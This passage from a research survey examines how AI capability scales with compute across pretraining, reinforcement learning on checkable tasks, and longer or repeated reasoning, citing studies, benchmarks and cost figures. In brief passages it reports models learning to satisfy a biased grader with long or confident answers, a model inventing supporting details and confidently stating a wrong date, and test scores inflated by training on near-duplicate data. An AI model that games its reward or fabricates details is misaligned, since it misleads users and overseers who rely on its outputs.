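In late 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI was disappointed with a model that had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. According to Ord's interview, this was the model later called GPT-4.5. Its improvement was hard to see, and it was worse than GPT-4 at quite a few things. Similar reports came from other companies. Ord concluded that the trend had changed just after GPT-4.

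The corrected formula suggests that diminishing returns could explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed, even if the power law held exactly. At GPT-4's compute, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data would have a predicted loss about 0.084 nats above the floor. Ten times the compute lowers that to about 0.055, which reduces the total loss by only about 1.5 percent. This is close to the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which brought clear gains on tests at no extra compute. GPT-4.5 needed a tenfold increase for a similar step. The calculation is rough, since it extends the formula well beyond the experiments and OpenAI's models had different designs and training text.

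By then developers also had a better use for extra compute: reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems. In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that it now brought far larger gains per operation than pretraining, though they still considered pretraining compute a primary driver of what models can do. They thought that OpenAI's o1 had used less than 10 percent more compute than GPT-4o, its likely starting point, and that using the same amount for further pretraining would have changed almost nothing. This fits the formula, in which 10 percent more compute lowers the loss above the floor by less than 2 percent.

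Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company can therefore release a new flagship model without a larger training run.

Developers were still doing large training runs when GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4, released a month earlier, is about 25 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. But such estimates combine pretraining with later training. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the total, so the total was a good approximation of pretraining compute. As later training grows, it becomes harder to infer the return to pretraining from the total. Closed models are even harder for outsiders to assess, because their developers keep the designs and parameter counts secret. *On the Limits of Scale* tested only models with public parameters for this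 reason.

### The supply of text

Hoffmann and colleagues' result made the supply of text a more urgent problem. Under their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, compared with about 3.5 times under the 2020 rule. They estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla. Such a run would take 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 26 times the estimate for Grok 4.

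A shortage of text would reduce the gains gradually at first. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the corrected formula predicts that ten times the compute would cut the loss above the floor by 34 percent if the model and the text could both grow, and by 29 percent if only the model could. With the text fixed, no increase in model size could cut it by more than 53 percent. The real limit may come sooner, because the formula fitted badly for the few models trained on less than one token per parameter, whose losses were unusually high.

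Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger collections of text to help only if the text was good. Ord says developers began with good sources such as Wikipedia and had to use others when those ran out. The summary of his interview attributes the end of easy gains from pretraining in 2024 to a shortage of high-quality text. That explanation is plausible, but the formula predicts small gains even with plenty of text, so GPT-4.5's results alone can't confirm it.

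Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, but Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments used each text at most once, so they don't show how much repetition helps. Developers can also have models write new text. Phi-4 is a language model known for the unusually large share of such text in its training data, and researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that producing the text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. Here compute supplied new training signal, much as self-play does in Go. But the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so phi-4 is good evidence that generated text can help a weaker model catch up, and much weaker evidence that the strongest models can replace human writing with their own.

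## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

A model can also learn from text it has written, if a program can check which attempts succeeded. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a pretrained language model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a verifier checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Companies turned to this reasoning training when larger pretraining runs disappointed them. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero are early examples of models trained this way.

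### How a model learns from its own solutions

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Their basic method repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per solution. It picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
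2. The verifier gives each solution a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it can run the code on test cases.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward for that problem. Researchers call the result the advantage.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely.
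5. The updated model writes the next batch of solutions.

Zoph and Le trained their controller in much the same way, with network designs instead of solutions. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 are correct, so Khatri and colleagues also stopped using problems that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time.

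The chance of learning anything from a problem therefore depends on how often the model already solves it:

| Success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0% |

More compute allows more attempts, but a model that solves a problem once in a million tries needs about a million attempts per success. Programs that explored at random had the same difficulty with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining reduces this difficulty, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics already solves many problems occasionally.

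Khatri and colleagues scaled up training by repeating the same problems. The extra compute produced new solutions but no new problems.

### What sets the ceiling and what sets the speed

Khatri and colleagues measured the share of correct solutions on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, one of their fits gave a B of about 2. With B = 2, the gain grows as follows:

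| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B), like the power laws of pretraining. An exponent of 2 is far higher than the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language-model loss. Performance therefore approaches the ceiling quickly, and more compute then adds little, so the height of the ceiling matters a great deal.

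The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run used 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its results up to 45,000. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute.

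Some technical details had a large effect on the ceiling. The program that writes solutions and the one that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences can distort the updates. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe varied by only about 0.02. Changing the update formula, using larger batches and allowing longer solutions also raised the ceiling.

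Other choices mostly affected speed. Sending new parameters to the solution-writing GPUs immediately after each update reduced idle time, so the model approached roughly the same ceiling sooner. But whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually changed little, but training became less efficient. In these tests, even the more precise arithmetic made little difference for the smaller model.

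Small runs can also make the worse method look better. Larger batches and longer solutions slowed early progress but led to better final results, so a developer who compared only the first few thousand GPU-hours would have rejected both.

Model size also had a large effect. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated with these results, identifies model size as the most effective of the options tested, but this comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fits a law for how pretraining changes the return curve of reinforcement learning.

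Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves also predict results on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both the S-shaped curve above and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic axis) to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350.

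Both curves fitted the first 200 steps well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, but less reliable for coding and planning. A good early fit therefore doesn't show how close a ceiling is, especially on tasks unlike the training problems.

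### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* in late 2025 that this training improves models much less efficiently than pretraining or longer reasoning. His main evidence is a pair of charts OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, while the same increase in compute per answer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

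The training line is about half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, scores rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Straight-line calculations from the two sets of readings give factors of about 4,300 and 7,400 for going from 20 to 80 percent, so Ord's figure is rounded up.

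Ord also thinks the training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably developed from it. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better when it reasoned at the same length, but it gained much more from reasoning about 30 times as long.

The early gains took little extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining in o1 and 10 percent as much in o3, so a tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9 percent. An xAI chart suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became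 too expensive.

Ord's most dramatic estimate is that matching the gain from one GPT model to the next, which came from about 100 times as much pretraining, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This assumes that 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the compute per answer, for which he cites Jones's work on Hex and a later estimate. But Jones found that each tenfold increase in training was worth about 15 times the compute per answer, so a hundredfold increase would be worth only about 225 times. By Ord's own rule, matching that would take about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is a twentieth of his estimate but still more than companies could soon afford.

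Readers also questioned Ord's explanation in the comments on *How well does RL scale* (2025), the forum version of his essay. He had linked the poor returns to a lack of information, since a solution of several thousand tokens produces a single right-or-wrong result, while pretraining has a target for almost every token. He estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. One commenter replied that a constant disadvantage shifts the return curve on a logarithmic axis without making it less steep. The slope would fall only if the disadvantage grew during training.

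Longer solutions could increase the compute used per training step. Ord noted that the solutions in DeepSeek's R1 paper lengthened steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, n, then total compute rises as n². A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which could halve the slope, as in the o1 chart. Ord thought this might explain part of the pattern, though he made some large assumptions. It also suggests that developers could improve the returns by controlling solution length.

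The same commenter thought more training problems would help. Companies had found it cheaper to add compute than to add problems, so models may have adapted too closely to a limited set of them. He guessed that matching the effect of 100 times as much pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, not a million.

Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping, so a model without it couldn't catch up just by thinking longer. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that developers then pay for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. He also admitted that his closing warning, that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, sounded stronger than he intended.

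Khatri and colleagues' results suggest another way to read the charts. With B = 2, going from 20 to 80 percent of a run's total gain takes only four times the compute. Ord used test scores rather than shares of a gain, so the scales differ. But his longest line joins o1 and o3, and OpenAI may have raised the ceiling between them by changing the model, the problems or the method. If so, progress depends more on finding such changes than on extending a run.

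### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what it can already do, pretraining limits the possible gains. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 using Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue's team found that the trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many.

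A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises its success on A to 90 percent but lowers its success on B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

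In ProRL, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion after training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours and led to solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The trained model rivalled larger ones on some tests.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Training usually raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved, training on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a programming test, adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024.

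Even an increase in Pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only about a 10 percent chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, although it could already produce the solution before training. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, changing the probabilities of existing strategies can raise or lower Pass@N.

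The test can also count lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess this way, but a correct answer among so many attempts is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues suggesting that the comparison could change if the reasoning were checked as well as the answer.

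Cheng and colleagues examined how the base and trained models reached their answers. They collected 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the solutions by main idea. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is faster.

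Sixteen solutions from the base model are too few to show that an approach is new. An approach that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. There is clearer evidence that training changes how often a model uses each approach than that it creates new ones.

In practice, the difference can be small. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check 10,000 answers. Better reliability can also make further training possible, because the model starts to occasionally solve problems that had been too hard.

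### Wei's rule and tasks without a verifier

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He reasoned that anyone who can verify solutions can build an environment for reinforcement learning. He also predicted that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei, then at OpenAI, calls the idea a rule instead of a law in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. "Rule" seems more accurate, since nobody has measured the proportionality.

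People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check answers in advance. For example, Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, provides tests for submitted code. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone check whether a named person is one, but Wei notes that this would still take some work.

Easy verification is not enough. All the mathematics problems Khatri and colleagues used had checkable answers, yet the ceilings they found depended on the model and the method. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve. Failure to train a model on a task therefore refutes it only if someone can show independently that the task is solvable, and without such a test the prediction risks becoming a tautology.

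For tasks without a simple check, such as writing, developers can use another model as the grader. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats improving the reward as another use of compute. Checking only the final result takes little compute but gives little information. A learned verifier can assess the intermediate steps, but running it takes compute that could have been used to generate more solutions.

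The grader's mistakes matter too. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones. If only 1 percent of the model's answers are good, about 92 percent of the accepted answers will be bad. Training can still work if the mistakes are random, because good answers earn a higher reward on average. But if the grader tends to accept long or confident answers, the model will learn to write those, and more compute would make the problem worse.

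In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025, Nathan Lambert doubted that developers could simply extend this training to web tasks, robots and scientific experiments. He argued that the training was suited to improving reasoning in areas a model had already seen in pretraining, and that learning entirely new areas was still an open research problem. Each physical system has its own set of possible actions. The real world also keeps changing, so a model would need continual training just to maintain its performance. He expected steady improvement in search and programming instead of a model that could act in any setting.

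Lambert also warned against treating higher test scores as proof of general progress. AI companies don't train on the test questions, but they pay for new data that looks almost the same. A model can then improve quickly on a test without improving as much on work less like the test.

Developers could avoid some of these problems if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to others. Cheng and colleagues found that this happens only sometimes. They trained Qwen and Gemma, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests of programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities, one got better while the other got worse.

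Their mathematical model offers an explanation. Let S be the strategies that training on mathematics favours and M the strategies that work on another task. After long training, the chance that the model picks a working strategy for the other task is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the given set. Suppose the base model chooses among three strategies with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The 50 and 20 percent strategies work on the new task, so it starts with a 70 percent chance of choosing well. If mathematics favours the 30 and 20 percent strategies, the chance falls to 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent. If S and M don't overlap, it falls to zero. The result depends on strong simplifying assumptions, but it shows how the same training can help on one task and harm performance on another.

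When Cheng and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with training on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on every type of task outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model declined less, perhaps because the solutions resembled its own, and on one difficult science test it scored higher than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

There is less evidence about writing and open-ended research. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investment firm's article, notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad asks for written proofs, which are harder to check than a final number, so the result may be a sign of transfer. But it doesn't show how much training on checkable answers contributed, and a proof still has a much clearer standard than an essay. Cheng and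 colleagues' tests also all had defined scoring procedures. Without a reliable way to score essays or research, developers lack a training signal, and researchers can't easily measure whether skills from mathematics have carried over.

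## Spending more compute on each answer

A user can spend more inference compute on a question by letting the model reason for longer or having it make many separate attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each token takes about two operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the preceding text. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each by a 70-billion-parameter model therefore take at least 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Training Chinchilla, a model of that size, took about four million times as much.

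In a long chain of reasoning, each step can build on earlier steps, including wrong ones. When a model makes separate attempts instead, mistakes in one don't carry over to the others, but neither do useful findings, and the final answer has to be chosen from the results.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts include at least one correct answer 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Without a verifier, a user who picks one of them at random still has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if a wrong answer turns up more than once or twice.

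Brown and colleagues measured the share of problems solved at least once (Pass@N), which they call coverage.

| Test | Model | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing real software) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| MATH (word problems) | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
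| CodeContests | Eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

At the time, the best published result for a single attempt on SWE-bench Lite was 43 percent, from a system that combined two stronger models. As the last row shows, more attempts at this scale could not help models that never wrote a correct program.

Many of the curves roughly followed

c = exp(a·k^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results gives 32 percent with 10 attempts, 50 percent with 100 and 65 percent with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 16 points, until coverage gets closer to 100 percent.

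Repeated attempts can also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. Whether a smaller model is the better choice depends on the task. For the same compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on MATH, but the larger model nearly always did better on CodeContests.

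MATH has no automatic verifier that a user could apply to a new problem, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. With the smaller Llama model, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the chosen answer was correct rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent with the selection method that improved most.

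A better selector might have found more correct answers. The researchers read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on an easier test, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90 percent of them. A verifier could therefore judge solutions by their reasoning as well as their final answer.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

The 56 percent on SWE-bench Lite depends on running the benchmark's own tests on all 250 attempts. Programmers who fix a new bug may have no such tests, and the tests they do have can be wrong. In 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same program. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

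Rejecting a correct program wastes compute, but the model can try again. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the opposite mistake, in which the tests accept a wrong program. On two programming benchmarks, they let models retry until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

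Such mistakes limit accuracy however many attempts the model makes. If 10 percent of a model's attempts are correct and another 5 percent are wrong but pass, the first accepted answer is correct two thirds of the time. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change that fraction. A stronger model that is right 70 percent of the time on its first attempt would still be more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models wrote more programs that were wrong but passed, and that even with unlimited compute, several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

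Across a set of tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise when the model is allowed more attempts. In a made-up example, a model tries 100 tasks and stops on each at the first answer that passes. On the easy half, each attempt has an 80 percent chance of being correct and a 1 percent chance of being wrong but passing. On the hard half, those chances are 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent.

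| Attempts allowed per task | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| 10 | 52 | 7 | 44 |
| 100 | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 62 | 38 | 24 |

After three attempts, the model has finished nearly all the easy tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a passing answer to a hard task is three times as likely to be wrong as right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after three attempts, even when compute is free.

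The experiments showed the same pattern. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. When wrong answers did even more harm, it was sometimes better not to use the model at all. But for some other models, wrong answers accumulated more slowly and the best limit was much higher. The researchers could not explain the difference. They tested only short programming tasks, with models from 2024 and earlier.

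### When longer reasoning brings little or does harm

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. It tested nine models from 2025 or shortly before: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, DeepSeek's R1, and two Qwen models.

One task gave the model a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant statistics or computer code, and then asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with the statistics and about 80 percent with the code. o3 became more accurate on the version with code when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

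R1 had the largest drop, from 70 to 30 percent with five distractions, but this came from a weaker comparison. The researchers let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so an answer might be long because the model had already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, several models did better when the researchers asked for more reasoning, yet when the models chose the length themselves, most were less accurate in their longer answers.

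The researchers built these tasks to expose failures, so they don't show how common the failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with long reasoning. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading information. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

Questions about obscure facts are a more ordinary case. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without internet access on three sets of factual questions. When o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on one test when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, and nothing from medium to high. Turning reasoning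 on could still help, and Gemini needed a minimum number of tokens to finish its reasoning.

Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers because the models declined fewer questions. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of questions it got wrong in one test rose by over 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, 95 percent of the new errors on that test were on questions it had previously declined. In one case, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up giving the wrong year fairly confidently.

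Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with information theory. More processing by a fixed model can't add information about a fact that the model doesn't contain and the question doesn't imply. If a model has learned only that someone was born in June, its best guess at the exact date will be right one time in 30, however long it reasons. Reasoning can find the answer to a mathematics problem because the answer follows from the question.

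Some models from 2026 also gain little from longer reasoning. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement in long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2 percent at low effort and 56.0 percent at maximum effort. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions about office documents, GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1 and 59.8 percent at four depths of reasoning, although the deepest used about twice the compute of the shallowest. A more powerful mode scored four points higher than the shallowest setting but took 6.8 times as long. Claude Opus 4.7 gained two points with longer reasoning.

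*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports better results on whether models handle words such as "here" and "this", whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 with very high effort, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models each scored slightly lower after one of the increases in effort. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at its low setting, so using a different model helped more here than giving GPT-5.2 its longest reasoning.

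These tests differ from those of 2025, so they don't show whether newer models would still miscount the fruit. They do show that the benefit of longer reasoning still depends heavily on the task. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes compute after the model has found the answer from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Scores can stay flat even when both kinds occur, if longer reasoning corrects about as many errors as it introduces.

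### Budgets of millions of tokens

A curve can also be flat because limits on time or on the number of steps stop the model before extra compute has any effect, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. The main experiment covered six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the text grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, either without feedback or with feedback after each one on whether it was correct.

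Results kept improving well beyond the usual compute budgets on several tests, including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Gains were smaller on others. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so testing with a small budget can underestimate how much models have improved.

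Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam depends on how a model spends its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier results in which accuracy peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens in a single response. In their own experiment, they kept each response within that limit but let the model reconsider and try again, and its score kept rising. Feedback on whether each answer was correct helped most on this exam and on a set of software repairs. A user with a new question has no such feedback, so the curves that include it overstate the gains to expect in ordinary use.

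Splitting the tokens among separate attempts worked best on medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam, where each attempt is just an answer. It worked worst when the model had to change files or run programs over many steps, probably because every new attempt has to repeat the earlier work.

*WybeCoder* (2026) compares the two approaches for programs that come with machine-checked proofs. When GPT-5 worked step by step, two separate attempts became better than one long one after 22 calls to the model. When the system divided the task into smaller goals and worked on them together, one long attempt remained better up to 1,200 calls. Across all the models tested, results showed no sign of levelling off over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. Proof checking makes this possible because an accepted proof, unlike an incomplete set of tests, doesn't leave some inputs unchecked.

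### Sixty-eight open problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten research problems, most of them in mathematics, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, nobody can calculate the return to compute.

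A month later, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented a test that avoids this selection effect. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, selecting those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of compute and 72 hours.

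GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

An accounting problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* gave Astra nearly double the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Astra's prices were not yet public, so the test charged it at about half the real rate, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the larger budget, Astra solved three problems instead of two, but Epoch AI did not count the third solution because it cost $405.

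Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom correctly conclude that spending more produces more solutions, but eleven times the money produced only two and a half times as many. They had not planned the extra attempts as a systematic test, so the exact ratio means little.

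The last row of the table is more informative. If the average chance of success on those 56 problems had been 2 percent per attempt, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance of 172 failures in a row. At 1 percent, it would take 100 attempts to have a 63 percent chance of solving a given problem. At roughly $1,000 per attempt, that would cost about $100,000.

Some failures may be due to Lean rather than the mathematics. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. Using Lean as the verifier takes much of the compute budget here, but an answer it accepts is almost certainly correct.

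The failures also did not mean the problems were out of reach. A later version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. It is impossible to tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from more compute per problem without data on OpenAI's spending and failed attempts.

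### Scores and costs on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The costs per game below assume 55 games, the number in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

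| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
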